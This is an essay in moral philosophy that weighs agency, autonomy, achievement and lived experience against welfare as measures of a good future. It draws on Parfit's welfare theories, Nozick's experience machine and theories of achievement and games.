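# Agency, achievement and lived experience as measures of a good future

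## What it means to value a future for more than its welfare

Philosophers have proposed agency, achievement and lived experience as measures of a good future, alongside the happiness of the people who live in it. The underlying question, whether a pleasant life is enough, is an old one about individual lives. The same question arises for a whole society if it is rich and skilled enough to make everyone happy without much help from the people themselves.

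Comparing two imagined futures makes this question easier to handle. In Guided World, advisers arrange each person's life. They find a woman the work that suits her, steer her towards friends she will like, and secretly fix every mistake she makes, so that a bad investment still pays out and a quarrel with her brother ends. People there are very happy. In Self-run World, people choose their own work and friends, make mistakes, live with the consequences, and are somewhat less happy. The two worlds have the same number of people, who live equally long, and hardly anyone in Self-run World is miserable. It doesn't matter whether the advisers are humans or machines. Which world is better, and why?

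Someone who prefers Self-run World may still think that nothing matters except how well people's lives go, depending on why they prefer it.

### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. This makes it narrower than goodness in general. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, points out that the serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting, and that a gift to charity can be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver. Welfare maximisation is the view that one future is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare. Since the two worlds have equal populations, a welfare maximiser only has to ask in which of them people's lives go better for them. The answer depends on what welfare consists of, and most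 philosophers start from Derek Parfit's (1984) classification in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. For a hedonist, Guided World is better, and the secret repairs make no difference because nobody feels them. Parfit, however, doubts that quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy share any common feeling. He suggests that one experience is better than another because the person prefers having it. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this version of hedonism, a tense, effortful afternoon in Self-run World could be better than a placid one in Guided World. We therefore have to stipulate that Guided World is happier by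 whichever measure of experience the hedonist favours.

According to desire theory, welfare consists of getting what one wants, or would want if informed. Parfit thinks this view is plausible only for desires about one's own life. If he meets a sick stranger and hopes she recovers, her recovery years later, unknown to him, does not make his life go better. But if he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they do, his life goes worse even if he never finds out. Guided World contains much deception of this kind, so desire theory seems to favour Self-run World.

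Another of Parfit's cases complicates that. A father tries to give his children a good start, then goes into exile. Their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes as a parent, but he never learns this. Parfit holds that on this theory the father has had a worse life, since he failed at something he wanted very much. In Guided World no child turns out badly, yet a father who wanted to be the one who raised them well may not have got his wish, because the advisers did much of it. In Self-run World some fathers get that wish and others fail outright. To choose between the worlds, a desire theorist needs to know how strongly people want to succeed by their own efforts and how often they do.

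According to objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and his list of bads includes deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. Crisp adds that a theorist may include autonomy. Self-run World does better on nearly all of these entries. But most of its advantage could disappear if happiness is also on the list and has a large weight, and a list alone doesn't specify how much each entry counts.

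Philosophers still dispute the boundaries of this classification. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Michael Plant discusses a supposed fourth theory, on which welfare consists in a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. A struggling artist illustrates the theory's appeal. She is poor and miserable but firmly judges that painting makes her life go better than accountancy would. A hedonist has to say that she is wrong, and the advisers in Guided World would presumably steer her into accountancy. Plant argues that this theory picks out the same lives as a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole, and he rejects both. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) addresses a different boundary. On his view, if a violinist takes pleasure in having a captive audience, then having one is itself good for her, in addition to the pleasure, and she misses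 that good if the guests are in fact ignoring her. So a theory of welfare can make pleasure central and still hold that it matters whether the thing enjoyed is real.

### Why the theories agree now and might not later

Most present decisions don't require a choice among the three theories of well-being. MacAskill (2025) observes in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that the theories give fairly similar advice about how to improve people's lives today. Money, education and health help people feel better, get what they want and acquire the things on most objective lists, and those things also tend to make people feel better.

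MacAskill and Moorhouse call this agreement a contingent fact about our world. A civilisation that could design minds could produce beings who live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, or beings who have every preference satisfied but little pleasant experience. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful but with no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, that future may have lost almost everything of value. On hedonism, a future of striving, understanding and friendship would instead waste resources that could have supported more happiness machines.

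The power to redesign minds includes the power to redesign desires, which puts desire theory in an odd position. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Chris Heathwood describes a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. A pill would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left, and you would end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed. Would the move be good for you?

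The answer depends on which desires count. One approach is to judge every possible life by the desires you actually have, which makes the Brand-New Life worse for you as long as you refuse it. If you accept it, however, your actual desires change, and the same approach now makes it the better life. This approach gives little guidance, because whether each option is better or worse depends on which one you pick. Parfit and Heathwood therefore judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it, and Heathwood accepts that this makes the Brand-New Life better for him. He also says that he would turn it down, and doesn't think that refusing would be irrational.

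If he is right, the advisers in Guided World can easily satisfy a desire theorist by removing any desire people have to run their own lives. An objective list theorist can still object. Desire theorists think deception is bad for people because they want to avoid it, whereas list theorists think people want to avoid it because it is bad for them. On the list theory, deception therefore remains bad for people even after the advisers have removed their desire to avoid it.

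### Agency, autonomy, achievement and lived experience

So far "running one's own life" has covered several different things.

Agency is forming aims and bringing about results through one's own decisions and actions. Autonomy is directing one's life by one's own values, without manipulation or domination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman similarly defines it as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. Other writers' accounts differ considerably in their details, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry identifies self-government as their common core.

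An achievement is a result that a person reaches through their own competent effort against difficulty. This definition follows the philosopher Gwen Bradford. On her account, as a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes it, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. Lived experience means going through life oneself, in contact with real people and events, not merely having pleasant experiences.

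People often have one of agency, autonomy, achievement and lived experience without another. A convert whom a cult has manipulated out of her old beliefs may show plenty of agency in planning and running a recruiting drive, but she has very little autonomy. A man who thinks hard about what he values and then hands his savings and schedule to a trusted friend has acted autonomously, but he then has little agency over either. A girl whose father bullies her into mastering a concerto has achieved something without directing her own life. Choosing and buttering one's own toast takes agency but is too easy to be an achievement, and winning the lottery isn't an achievement because it doesn't take competence. A woman who sits with her dying mother is living through one of the main events of her life, though she has nothing to achieve and little to decide. Someone who worked out a hard proof in a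 simulated office with simulated colleagues would have achieved the proof but missed most of what "lived experience" means here.

People in Guided World therefore still have some agency. They form aims and act on them, and their friends are real. A surgeon there might perform a difficult operation without a slip. The advisers had nothing to repair, so by Bradford's definition the achievement is hers. In her next operation she cuts the wrong vessel, the advisers put it right, and the patient recovers just as well. That result is not her achievement, but she cannot tell the two operations apart. No one in Guided World can know which results are their own, or bear the consequences of their own mistakes and answer for them.

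### Four roles that agency might have

People who say that agency matters to how good a future is may mean any of four things. The table uses "agency" for brevity, but the same four claims can be made about autonomy, achievement or lived experience.

| Role | The claim | Can a welfare maximiser accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Means to welfare | Running their own lives tends to make people happier, or better at getting what they want | Yes |
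| Part of welfare | Running her own life is itself good for a person and adds to her welfare | Yes |
| Condition on welfare | Happiness counts for less when a person does not run her own life | Depends on what "counts for less" means |
| Value separate from welfare | A future is better if people run their own lives, even if their lives go no better for them | No |

Agency as a means matters a great deal in practice but hardly at all in this example. The description of the two worlds already includes any happiness people get from making their own decisions, and Guided World is still happier. Someone who still objects that the advisers would make mistakes, or that people would grow bored, is doubting that description. Such doubts are reasonable about any real proposal, but they don't show that agency is valuable in itself.

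If agency is part of welfare, people can be less happy without being worse off. The people of Self-run World may have more welfare than those of Guided World, because they have agency that the others lack. If so, a welfare maximiser should prefer Self-run World.

The idea of a condition comes from the end of Parfit's appendix. Hedonists, he notes, ask whether knowledge or rational activity would be worth anything to a person who neither enjoyed nor wanted it. They answer no, and infer that all the value lay in the enjoyment. Parfit replies that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps what is good for someone is to be engaged in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to be, and either half alone has little or no value. If agency is a part of what makes a life good, it adds value to any life, so even a wretched person gains something from being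 in charge of her affairs. If it is a condition, it only determines how much a person's happiness is worth, so a wretched person, who has no happiness, gains nothing from it.

"Counts for less" is ambiguous. If it means that unearned or managed happiness does the person less good, then Guided World has less welfare than it seemed to, and welfare maximisation could still be true. If it means that the person gets the full benefit but the benefit adds less to the value of the future, then welfare maximisation is false.

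Only the claim of separate value clearly goes beyond welfare maximisation. *Achievement, wellbeing, and value (2016)*, a survey article, starts from the fact that people sometimes sacrifice their own well-being for an achievement, and that the sacrifice can seem worthwhile. If it was worthwhile and the achiever did end up worse off, its worth must come from something other than her well-being, perhaps from the achievement being good in itself or from the meaning it gives to her life. Heathwood also separates how meaningful a life is from what benefits the person living it. A defender of welfare can answer that the achiever did not lose on balance, because the achievement was itself part of how well her life went. A more general objection to separate values is that nothing except well-being ultimately matters morally, a thought that Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, admits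 is appealing. Anyone who prefers Self-run World on grounds of separate value has to say that it is better even though its people are worse off, and explain what makes up for their loss.

Many apparent disagreements about the two worlds are about which of these roles the speakers have in mind. Two people may both prefer Self-run World, one because he expects the happiness in Guided World not to last and the other because she thinks self-direction is good for people whatever they feel. Convincing them that the happiness would last would change his preference but not hers. A third person may agree with the hedonist that Guided World is the better future but still try to stop anyone from building it, because they think nobody has the right to manage other adults in secret. Crisp notes that this position is consistent, because a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications.

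Different kinds of evidence bear on the different roles agency might play. Philosophers can compare imagined futures that differ in agency but not in happiness. This is the cleanest way to look for a value separate from welfare, but it relies on judgements about very strange cases. Surveys can measure how widely people share those judgements, though a respondent who prefers Self-run World may just be thinking of agency as a means. Life satisfaction surveys don't isolate agency either because, as Plant notes, people rate their lives by their own standards, so a person who prizes independence has already counted it in her score. Experiments in which people pay to keep a decision in their own hands can show that they want control beyond what it earns them. A desire theorist can treat this as direct evidence about welfare, but to a hedonist it may only show that people want something that does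 them no good. Studies of real lives, such as those of people who lose their jobs, are the best evidence on agency as a means because researchers can trace what happens to mood and health afterwards, but they cannot detect a value that makes no difference to how anyone feels, behaves or rates her life.

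## Thought experiments about trading real life for good experience

Guided World leaves people with real friends and real work. To test whether experience is all that matters, philosophers usually start with a more extreme case, in which someone gives up everything except the experiences. The standard version is the experience machine, from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Nozick's three machines

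In one thought experiment, neuropsychologists have a machine that can give a person any experience she wants. She floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. While she is inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after anyone else. Would you plug in for life?

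Nozick expects you to refuse, and he gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in the tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Finally, the tank confines people to a reality that other people have made up, and many want to stay open to something deeper.

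How much a person loses in the tank depends on how it works. If it plays back a recorded life, she decides nothing. But Bramble (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, that the tank could instead offer her better options than she has outside and let her choose among them. She could then show some courage in a simulated fire, and the "blob" objection would be much weaker.

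Nozick restated the experience machine case in *The Examined Life* (1989). This time the person enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. He asks whether this would be the very best life, or tied for best, as it should be if all that matters is how a life feels. He also gives an example without a machine, saying that few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life that rested on deceptions the child never detected, in which critics only pretend to admire his art, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Such a man wants his family to love him, not just the pleasure of thinking that they do.

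Nozick holds that connection with reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. He denies that the machine is bad merely because it frustrates a desire, since plugging in would then be fine for anyone who wanted to. He therefore sides with the list theorist in the dispute about advisers who remove people's wish not to be deceived. The connection he has in mind is active and includes exploring the world, changing it, and actually and freely choosing. He doesn't object to a short stay in the machine, which might be pleasant or even instructive.

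The 1974 passage describes two more machines, each of which supplies something the tank leaves out. The transformation machine turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remains herself. Nozick thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank, and he concludes that something must matter besides experience and character. The result machine produces in the world any result the person would have produced herself. If she would have founded a hospital, the hospital appears and its patients recover.

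Nozick doesn't specify whether the user of the result machine is still in the tank. If she is, she lacks both agency and contact with reality. To separate the two, suppose she lives in the town, walks the wards and knows the patients, while the machine does all the planning and hiring she would have done. She has as much contact with reality as any founder, and the hospital is as good as if she had founded it herself. The only difference is that the machine did the work. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something must be thinking of agency or achievement. Nozick finds it most disturbing that these machines live "our lives for us".

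The advisers in Guided World act as a result machine when people fail. The surgeon whose slip they repair trains, decides and operates, so she keeps more agency than the hospital's founder. But the founder's machine delivers only what the founder would have achieved herself, while the advisers deliver what the surgeon failed to achieve. If the advisers told the surgeon about every repair, she would be back in contact with reality, but the repaired results still wouldn't be hers. An open version of Guided World should therefore satisfy someone who objects only to the secrecy, but not someone who cares about agency.

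### The argument against hedonism

Nozick never set his argument out in steps. Fred Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. The most familiar one starts from what people would choose:

1. If people could plug in for life, most of them would refuse.
2. They would refuse because something matters to them besides how their lives feel.
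3. If something matters to people in this way, it is good for them.
4. Therefore something besides experience is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, challenges the inference from what people care about to what is good for them. He argues that this inference is easy to miss because "matters" can mean either. If it matters to someone whether it rains today, that shows only that she has hopes about the weather. A critic of hedonism could justify the inference with the simplest desire theory, on which getting whatever you want is good for you. But most philosophers who appeal to the experience machine reject that theory because people often want things that do them no good.

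The critic could say instead that when nearly everyone wants something for its own sake, this is evidence that it is good. Silverstein responds by imagining a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone craves smoking for its own sake, takes no pleasure in it, and turns down a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for these people. Such desires can therefore mislead, although they may still count for something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry accordingly recommends treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The proposed explanation is that so many people care about reality because reality is good for them, and the argument fails if somebody finds a better one.

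Bramble thinks that the choice was never essential. Imagining the offer just helps the reader to see that plugging in would not be best for a person, whereas hedonism implies that it would be. Eden Lin drops the choice altogether. Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares two people, A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same from the inside. A lives in the real world and B lives in an experience machine, with nobody who cares about him or depends on him. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, state the argument like this:

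1. A has more welfare than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more welfare than B.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Lin claims that this gives some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one. Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, imagines two women in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and runs her own life, while Q has had P's experiences fed to her by a machine since birth. Crisp concedes that most people will recoil from the claim that P and Q are equally well off.

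Weijers and Nicholls's title refers to a difficulty with such pairs. In Nozick's original case, people have to give up some happiness to stay in the real world. Here they don't, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose A's life just in case. That is a good objection to asking people which life they would pick, but it seems weaker against Lin's premise, which is about how well the two lives go. A person who was only hedging would say that the lives are probably equally good. However, because nobody has to give up happiness for reality in this comparison, it can't show how much happiness reality is worth, and anyone choosing between Guided World and Self-run World needs a rough idea of that.

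A hedonist might also reject the second premise. Bramble describes a theory of Feldman's on which a pleasure adds more to someone's welfare if it is pleasure in something true. On this theory, A would be better off than B, but welfare would no longer depend only on how a life feels. A hedonist who accepts it therefore can't assume that the happier people of Guided World are better off.

### Other explanations of the refusal

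Most hedonists accept that people recoil from the machine and try to explain why in a way that doesn't count against hedonism.

People may refuse to plug in because they expect the machine to go wrong. If the power might fail or the operators might be sadists, even a hedonist would have good reason to stay out. Silverstein doesn't rely on this reply, since anyone who can imagine the technology can imagine it working. Bramble suggests asking whether plugging in would be best for someone if nothing went wrong. But Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, warns that telling readers to ignore a danger may not stop them reacting to it. She thinks their feelings might soften if they heard in detail why the danger was absent. Lin's comparison leaves less room for this worry, because the reader can look back on two finished lives in which nothing went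 wrong.

People may also refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they have. In 1994 Adam Kolber reversed the case by asking whether you would leave a machine if you learned you were already in one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people are averse to plugging in and most are also averse to coming out, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than a love of reality. Bramble replies that this bias may well explain what people would choose without affecting the judgement that a life in the tank isn't the best one, though he allows that it might distort that judgement too. There is less room for the bias in Crisp's version, where Q has been in the machine since birth and neither life is the reader's own. A refusal to come out also doesn't show that a person places no value on reality, since she may simply value her familiar life more.

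Concern for other people is harder to remove from these thought experiments. Nozick lets everybody plug in, and Lin's B has no dependants. But as the encyclopedia notes, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that the person in the real world contributes something to it and the person in the machine doesn't, so readers may be responding to a moral difference between the lives. An anti-hedonist can reply with a case in which the real novelist finishes her book and dies expecting readers, but the only manuscript burns the next day. If her life still seems to have gone better for her than its copy in the tank, her contribution to the world can't be the reason.

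Silverstein doubts that even this would isolate welfare. A life in the tank may strike people as ugly, or as unworthy of a human being, without being bad for the person who lives it. The philosopher James Griffin insists that he wants contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, but Silverstein finds no argument for this and suspects that nobody can reliably tell judgements about welfare from these other judgements. The reply defends hedonism as a theory of welfare, but it doesn't help someone who wants to maximise welfare if the value missing from the tank also helps to make a future good.

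The most ambitious reply explains the intuition as a by-product of habits that usually make people happy. Silverstein draws on a psychological theory from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, according to which people come to want things for their own sake because those things have brought them happiness before. Someone who repeatedly finds that being deceived ends in misery comes to want the truth even when it won't make her happier. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. If these claims are right, people would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true, because their desires formed in a world where losing touch with reality makes them unhappy, and the machine is a rare exception. Crisp tells a similar story about achievement. Early hunters who brought home more meat presumably won a larger share of it, along with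 status, so they would have benefited from valuing accomplishment.

Bramble asks why someone who has learned to want contact with reality for herself should come to feel that it is good for people in general, which he thinks isn't clear. He finds the anti-hedonist judgement highly intuitive himself, but doubts that he has the desires that are meant to produce it. He also asks which intuitions about well-being would survive the same argument. Crisp accepts that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on culture, since all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. Silverstein goes further and takes the origin of our desires as a sign that only happiness is good. That seems too quick. A girl may start to love mathematics because her teacher praises her, but it doesn't follow that praise is the only good thing about mathematics.

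In another reply, Crisp challenges the value of agency directly. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, regardless of who brings them about. He thinks they should therefore be suspicious of the idea that it is better for a person to bring about a result herself than for the result merely to occur. But a person's achieving something is also part of what happens. A consequentialist can count the surgeon's skill as part of the outcome and want as much of it as possible, without caring whose it is.

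### Two parts of well-being

*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) argues that people who think about the machine are calculating a trade-off between two parts of well-being, rather than detecting what is valuable. The subjective part is how well the person is doing, and the objective part is how well her life is going. The machine offers a large gain in the first and a loss in the second. This account differs from the replies so far, which treat the conflict between people's intuitions as a sign that some of them are mistaken.

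On this view, two people can disagree about plugging in without either being confused. Someone in constant pain has much more to gain from the tank than someone who is already content, and may reasonably accept the loss. Stevenson also complains that the experiments he discusses made people choose between the machine and reality without letting them answer "I don't know", and one would expect that answer when the trade-off is close. His proposal would also explain why Lin's pair seems easier to judge than Nozick's offer, because A and B are doing equally well and there is nothing to trade.

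A hedonist won't accept that the objective part belongs to well-being, and the proposal doesn't prove that it does. But if well-being does have two parts, the proposal explains the pattern of intuitions. It implies that the people in Guided World are doing better, but leaves open how much worse their lives are going.

### What the argument leaves open

If the anti-hedonist is right that A has more welfare than B, then welfare depends on more than experience. But B lacks much besides agency, including real friends and true beliefs, and any of these could explain the difference. A desire theorist can simply say that A got more of what he wanted.

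Thought experiments can't isolate the value of agency by comparing two lives that feel the same and differ only in agency, because no such pair exists. If one woman founds a hospital and another has a machine do it for her, their experiences can match only if the second woman falsely believes that she did the work. The best available test is probably to hold the amount of deception fixed by comparing the second woman with a third, who is equally wrong about who founded the hospital in the next town. If the second woman's mistake seems worse, the lack of agency or achievement may explain why.

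Even then, it might be worse for her, or it might only make the world less good. In Crisp's last case, R writes a great novel, makes discoveries and runs her own life, like P, but takes no pleasure in any of it. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for R. If he is right, agency and achievement don't add to a person's welfare on their own, though they could still affect how much her happiness is worth. Someone who thinks it good that R wrote her novel, even though writing it did nothing for her, is claiming a value separate from welfare.

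## Arguments that achievement has value of its own

Anyone who makes that claim has to explain what makes the novel an achievement, and why achievements are good even when they give no pleasure. A mountain climb is a simpler case. A woman walks up a steep path for seven hours, which takes most of her strength, although a free lift runs beside the path. A man who spent the morning in bed takes the lift and reaches the summit when she does, and they look at the same view. Was her climb good in any way beyond the exercise and enjoyment it gave her?

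### Difficulty and the will

Gwen Bradford gives the fullest answer in her book *Achievement* (2015) and summarizes it in a guest post, *Featured Philosop-her* (2016). She defines an achievement as a difficult process together with the product it competently causes, even if that product is worthless. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement, and arriving by helicopter would hardly have been one. The man in the lift doesn't meet the difficulty condition, even if he planned his day well.

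Bradford measures difficulty by effort alone, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. As von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford denies that complexity makes an activity difficult in itself. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. She also counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, someone who made a faint effort for long enough would count as doing something harder than someone who exerted themselves fully for an hour. The threshold varies with the kind of activity and is lower for board games than for marathons. Von Kriegstein objects that every activity belongs to many kinds. The same climb might be difficult for a country walk but easy for mountaineering, and it seems strange that whether the climber has achieved anything should depend on how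 somebody classifies the climb.

Competence requires, roughly, that someone climbing a mountain has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions will get her to the top. If she set out for the village shop, took a wrong turning in fog and reached the summit by accident, her climb would be just as hard as a planned one but wouldn't be an achievement. An achievement can involve some luck, since the winner of a very close race still deserves the credit.

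Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty, which people usually try to avoid, could be good. Perfectionism is the theory that it is good to develop and exercise characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists since Aristotle have included reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Making an effort exercises the will, and acting competently exercises reason. An achievement does both in a single process, which she thinks gives it some further value. The lift makes the woman's climb unnecessary as a way of getting to the top, but it doesn't change how she exercises these capacities, because she would have strained just as hard on a mountain without one.

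Bradford offers too little argument for including the will. Von Kriegstein suspects that some readers will agree that the will is worth exercising well, but will think this means choosing what is right rather than trying hard. Saying that a hard climb is good also differs from saying that it is good for the climber. Hirji (2018) notes in *Not Always Worth the Effort* that she and Bradford both use perfectionism as a theory of value, not of well-being. By contrast, Simon Keller, whom she cites, holds that reaching a goal adds more to a person's welfare the more effort it took. A welfare maximiser could accept Keller's view, but would have to reject Bradford's if the value of the climb adds nothing to anyone's welfare.

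### Complex goals

Thomas Hurka also thinks that difficult activities are good, but he looks for their value in their structure. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he argues that people in Nozick's experience machine lack two connections with reality, knowledge and achievement. A person has knowledge when her beliefs match the world, and she achieves something when she makes the world match her aims by more than luck. He thinks knowledge is better when general truths explain many particular ones, and an achievement is likewise better when someone reaches a goal by way of many other goals.

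Hurka illustrates this with a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person achieves without relying on luck scores one unit, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the woman has to climb a snow gully before the sun softens it and then cross a ridge before the afternoon storms. To climb the gully she must start before dawn and choose the right line, and to cross the ridge she must save her strength and read the clouds. These four goals score 1 each, the gully and the ridge score 3 each, and the summit scores 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would score only 7. If a rockfall stops her just below the top, she loses the summit's 7 units and keeps the other 10. The man in the lift had almost nothing to do on the way, so his summit scores 1 or 2.

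Hurka would give extra value to goals that are varied or precise, or that extend over more time or more objects. He also suggests that repeating the same kind of task may have little value. If the path consisted of ten thousand identical steps cut into the rock, the woman would strain as hard as before, so for Bradford her climb would be just as valuable, but on Hurka's model it would lose most of its worth. Hurka admits that he can't say why people admire raw strength in weightlifting but not the physical feats of a pie-eating contest. His model also seems to leave out what is impressive about the last hour of a climb, when she has nothing left to plan and has to keep going.

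### Games and chosen difficulty

The woman could have taken the lift and deliberately chose a worse way of reaching the top. Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, thinks this is typical of games, and defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka uses golf to explain the three parts of the full definition:

- The *prelusory goal* is a result that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that a ball goes into a hole.
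- The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's willing acceptance of those rules because they make the game possible.

Suppose a woman wants to stand on a mountain's summit, and her rule is that she may not take the lift. Standing on the summit is her prelusory goal, meaning one that can be described without mentioning the game's rules. She is playing a game if she accepts the rule because she wants to climb, but not if she climbs only because the lift has broken down. Hurka makes the same point about a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine.

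Suits defends the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked. He imagines a utopia that supplies every need, where one character takes up carpentry even though he could order a house by telepathy. Suits concludes that people there would mainly play games, and that doing so is the supreme intrinsic good. Hurka accepts only that it is one intrinsic good among several. He thinks its value comes from difficulty and from loving difficulty for its own sake, because he holds that if something is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good. Benevolence, for example, is good because it is a love of other people's happiness. The woman's climb has value from both sources, while the reluctant farmer's harvest has value only from difficulty.

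According to Hurka, producing something good makes a difficult activity better in itself, in addition to the value of what it produces. A farmer's hard work, for example, is better in itself because it feeds his family. Or suppose a woman climbs a mountain path for the challenge when she could take a lift. Before the lift was built, a doctor climbed the same path to save a patient in a hut at the top. The doctor's climb was just as hard, and she may have loved it just as much. Unavoidable difficulty can therefore have everything that chosen difficulty has, and also produce something good. Once the lift is running, a doctor who chooses to walk only delays her patient's treatment. For Bradford, the two climbs have the same essential value if they take the same effort, although the doctor's has a far more valuable product.

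This doesn't show that a world without lifts is better. Hurka cites a similar observation by G. E. Moore, that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain. The doctor's achievement requires a sick patient, and a world with no sick patients may be better overall even though it lacks that achievement.

Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes two reasons for playing games. In achievement play, someone wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. In striving play, she tries to win for the sake of the struggle. For example, Nguyen tries hard to win every racquetball game against his wife, but he might sensibly refuse free professional lessons offered only to him, because they are evenly matched and the lessons could make the games less of a struggle. He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if people try to win, but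 in which failing is the best part. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the funniest moment is when everyone falls over.

If the woman is a striving climber, she has to want the summit while she climbs, but she may not mind much if a storm turns her back near the top. Nguyen thinks that many people strive for an aesthetic experience of what they are doing, such as the feeling that their abilities are only just good enough for the climb. Climbing brought Nguyen himself joy until he began chasing scores, according to Science Friday's notice of his newer book on keeping score.

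Hurka (2021) agrees that games provide such experiences, but doubts that these experiences contribute as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that achievement alone can't explain the varied ways people play, and that aesthetic value is at least as important. Hurka might explain the refused lessons by saying that a close match is harder to win and therefore a better achievement. Twister is harder for him to explain, because its players enjoy failing. In the other half of *Games and the Good*, John Tasioulas treats play itself as the main good of games. *Games and the Good Life* defends a pluralist view that includes both play and achievement.

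A hedonist can accept much of what Nguyen says. If the climb is valuable because of how the struggle feels, a good enough simulation would be just as valuable. Showing that the climb has value separate from welfare requires an argument more like Bradford's or Hurka's.

### Hard cases

Bradford's view implies that reaching the summit is no achievement for a mountain guide who walks the path every day and arrives barely out of breath. Bradford says the same of a virtuoso who effortlessly plays a Paganini caprice, though it would be an achievement for nearly any other violinist. Von Kriegstein objects that, on this view, Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a child who tried equally hard to swim a mile.

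Hirji thinks that playing with ease is part of the virtuoso's achievement, because it shows how far he has perfected his skill. Bradford might reply that the real achievement was his years of practice. But Hirji says that if the virtuoso injures his wrist and never gives the concert, he has achieved less than if he had played. Hirji therefore replaces the difficulty condition with a requirement that the activity test the limits of some valuable capacity, such as creativity, physical ability or the will. The guide's daily walk wouldn't meet this requirement, but an effortless ascent of a rock face at the limit of her skill would. Hurka's scoring gives the guide more credit, since it counts the goals she reaches and not her effort.

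Hirji's other main example comes from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling and freedom and writes classics, while Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off, so she writes only a few middling sonnets. If only effort counts, Judith's achievement is at least as great as William's, and it grows as more people get in her way. Hirji says that Judith achieves a great deal as an exercise of will but little as a poet. The woman on the mountain struggles with the climb itself, whereas Judith struggles mostly with things that keep her from writing. Hardship in Self-run World could be of either kind, so a defender of achievement can't count all of it in that world's favour.

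One objection is that some difficult tasks seem pointless. Someone who owns a washing machine, for example, seems to have no reason to wash clothes on a washboard. Bradford replies that people do choose difficulty for its own sake, since they bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better. She adds that more valuable achievements, such as raising a family, are usually a better use of their time. That may be enough of an answer for a busy person, but on her view someone with a free afternoon still has some reason to use the washboard. Hurka can say that scrubbing is too repetitive to be worth much.

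*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) holds that people don't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A woman who fills her rucksack with stones before walking up a mountain shouldn't expect extra credit. However, what counts as arbitrary depends on her goal. Walking is already arbitrary if she only wants to be at the summit, but it is the whole point if she wants to climb the mountain. Even the stones might make sense if she is training to carry loads.

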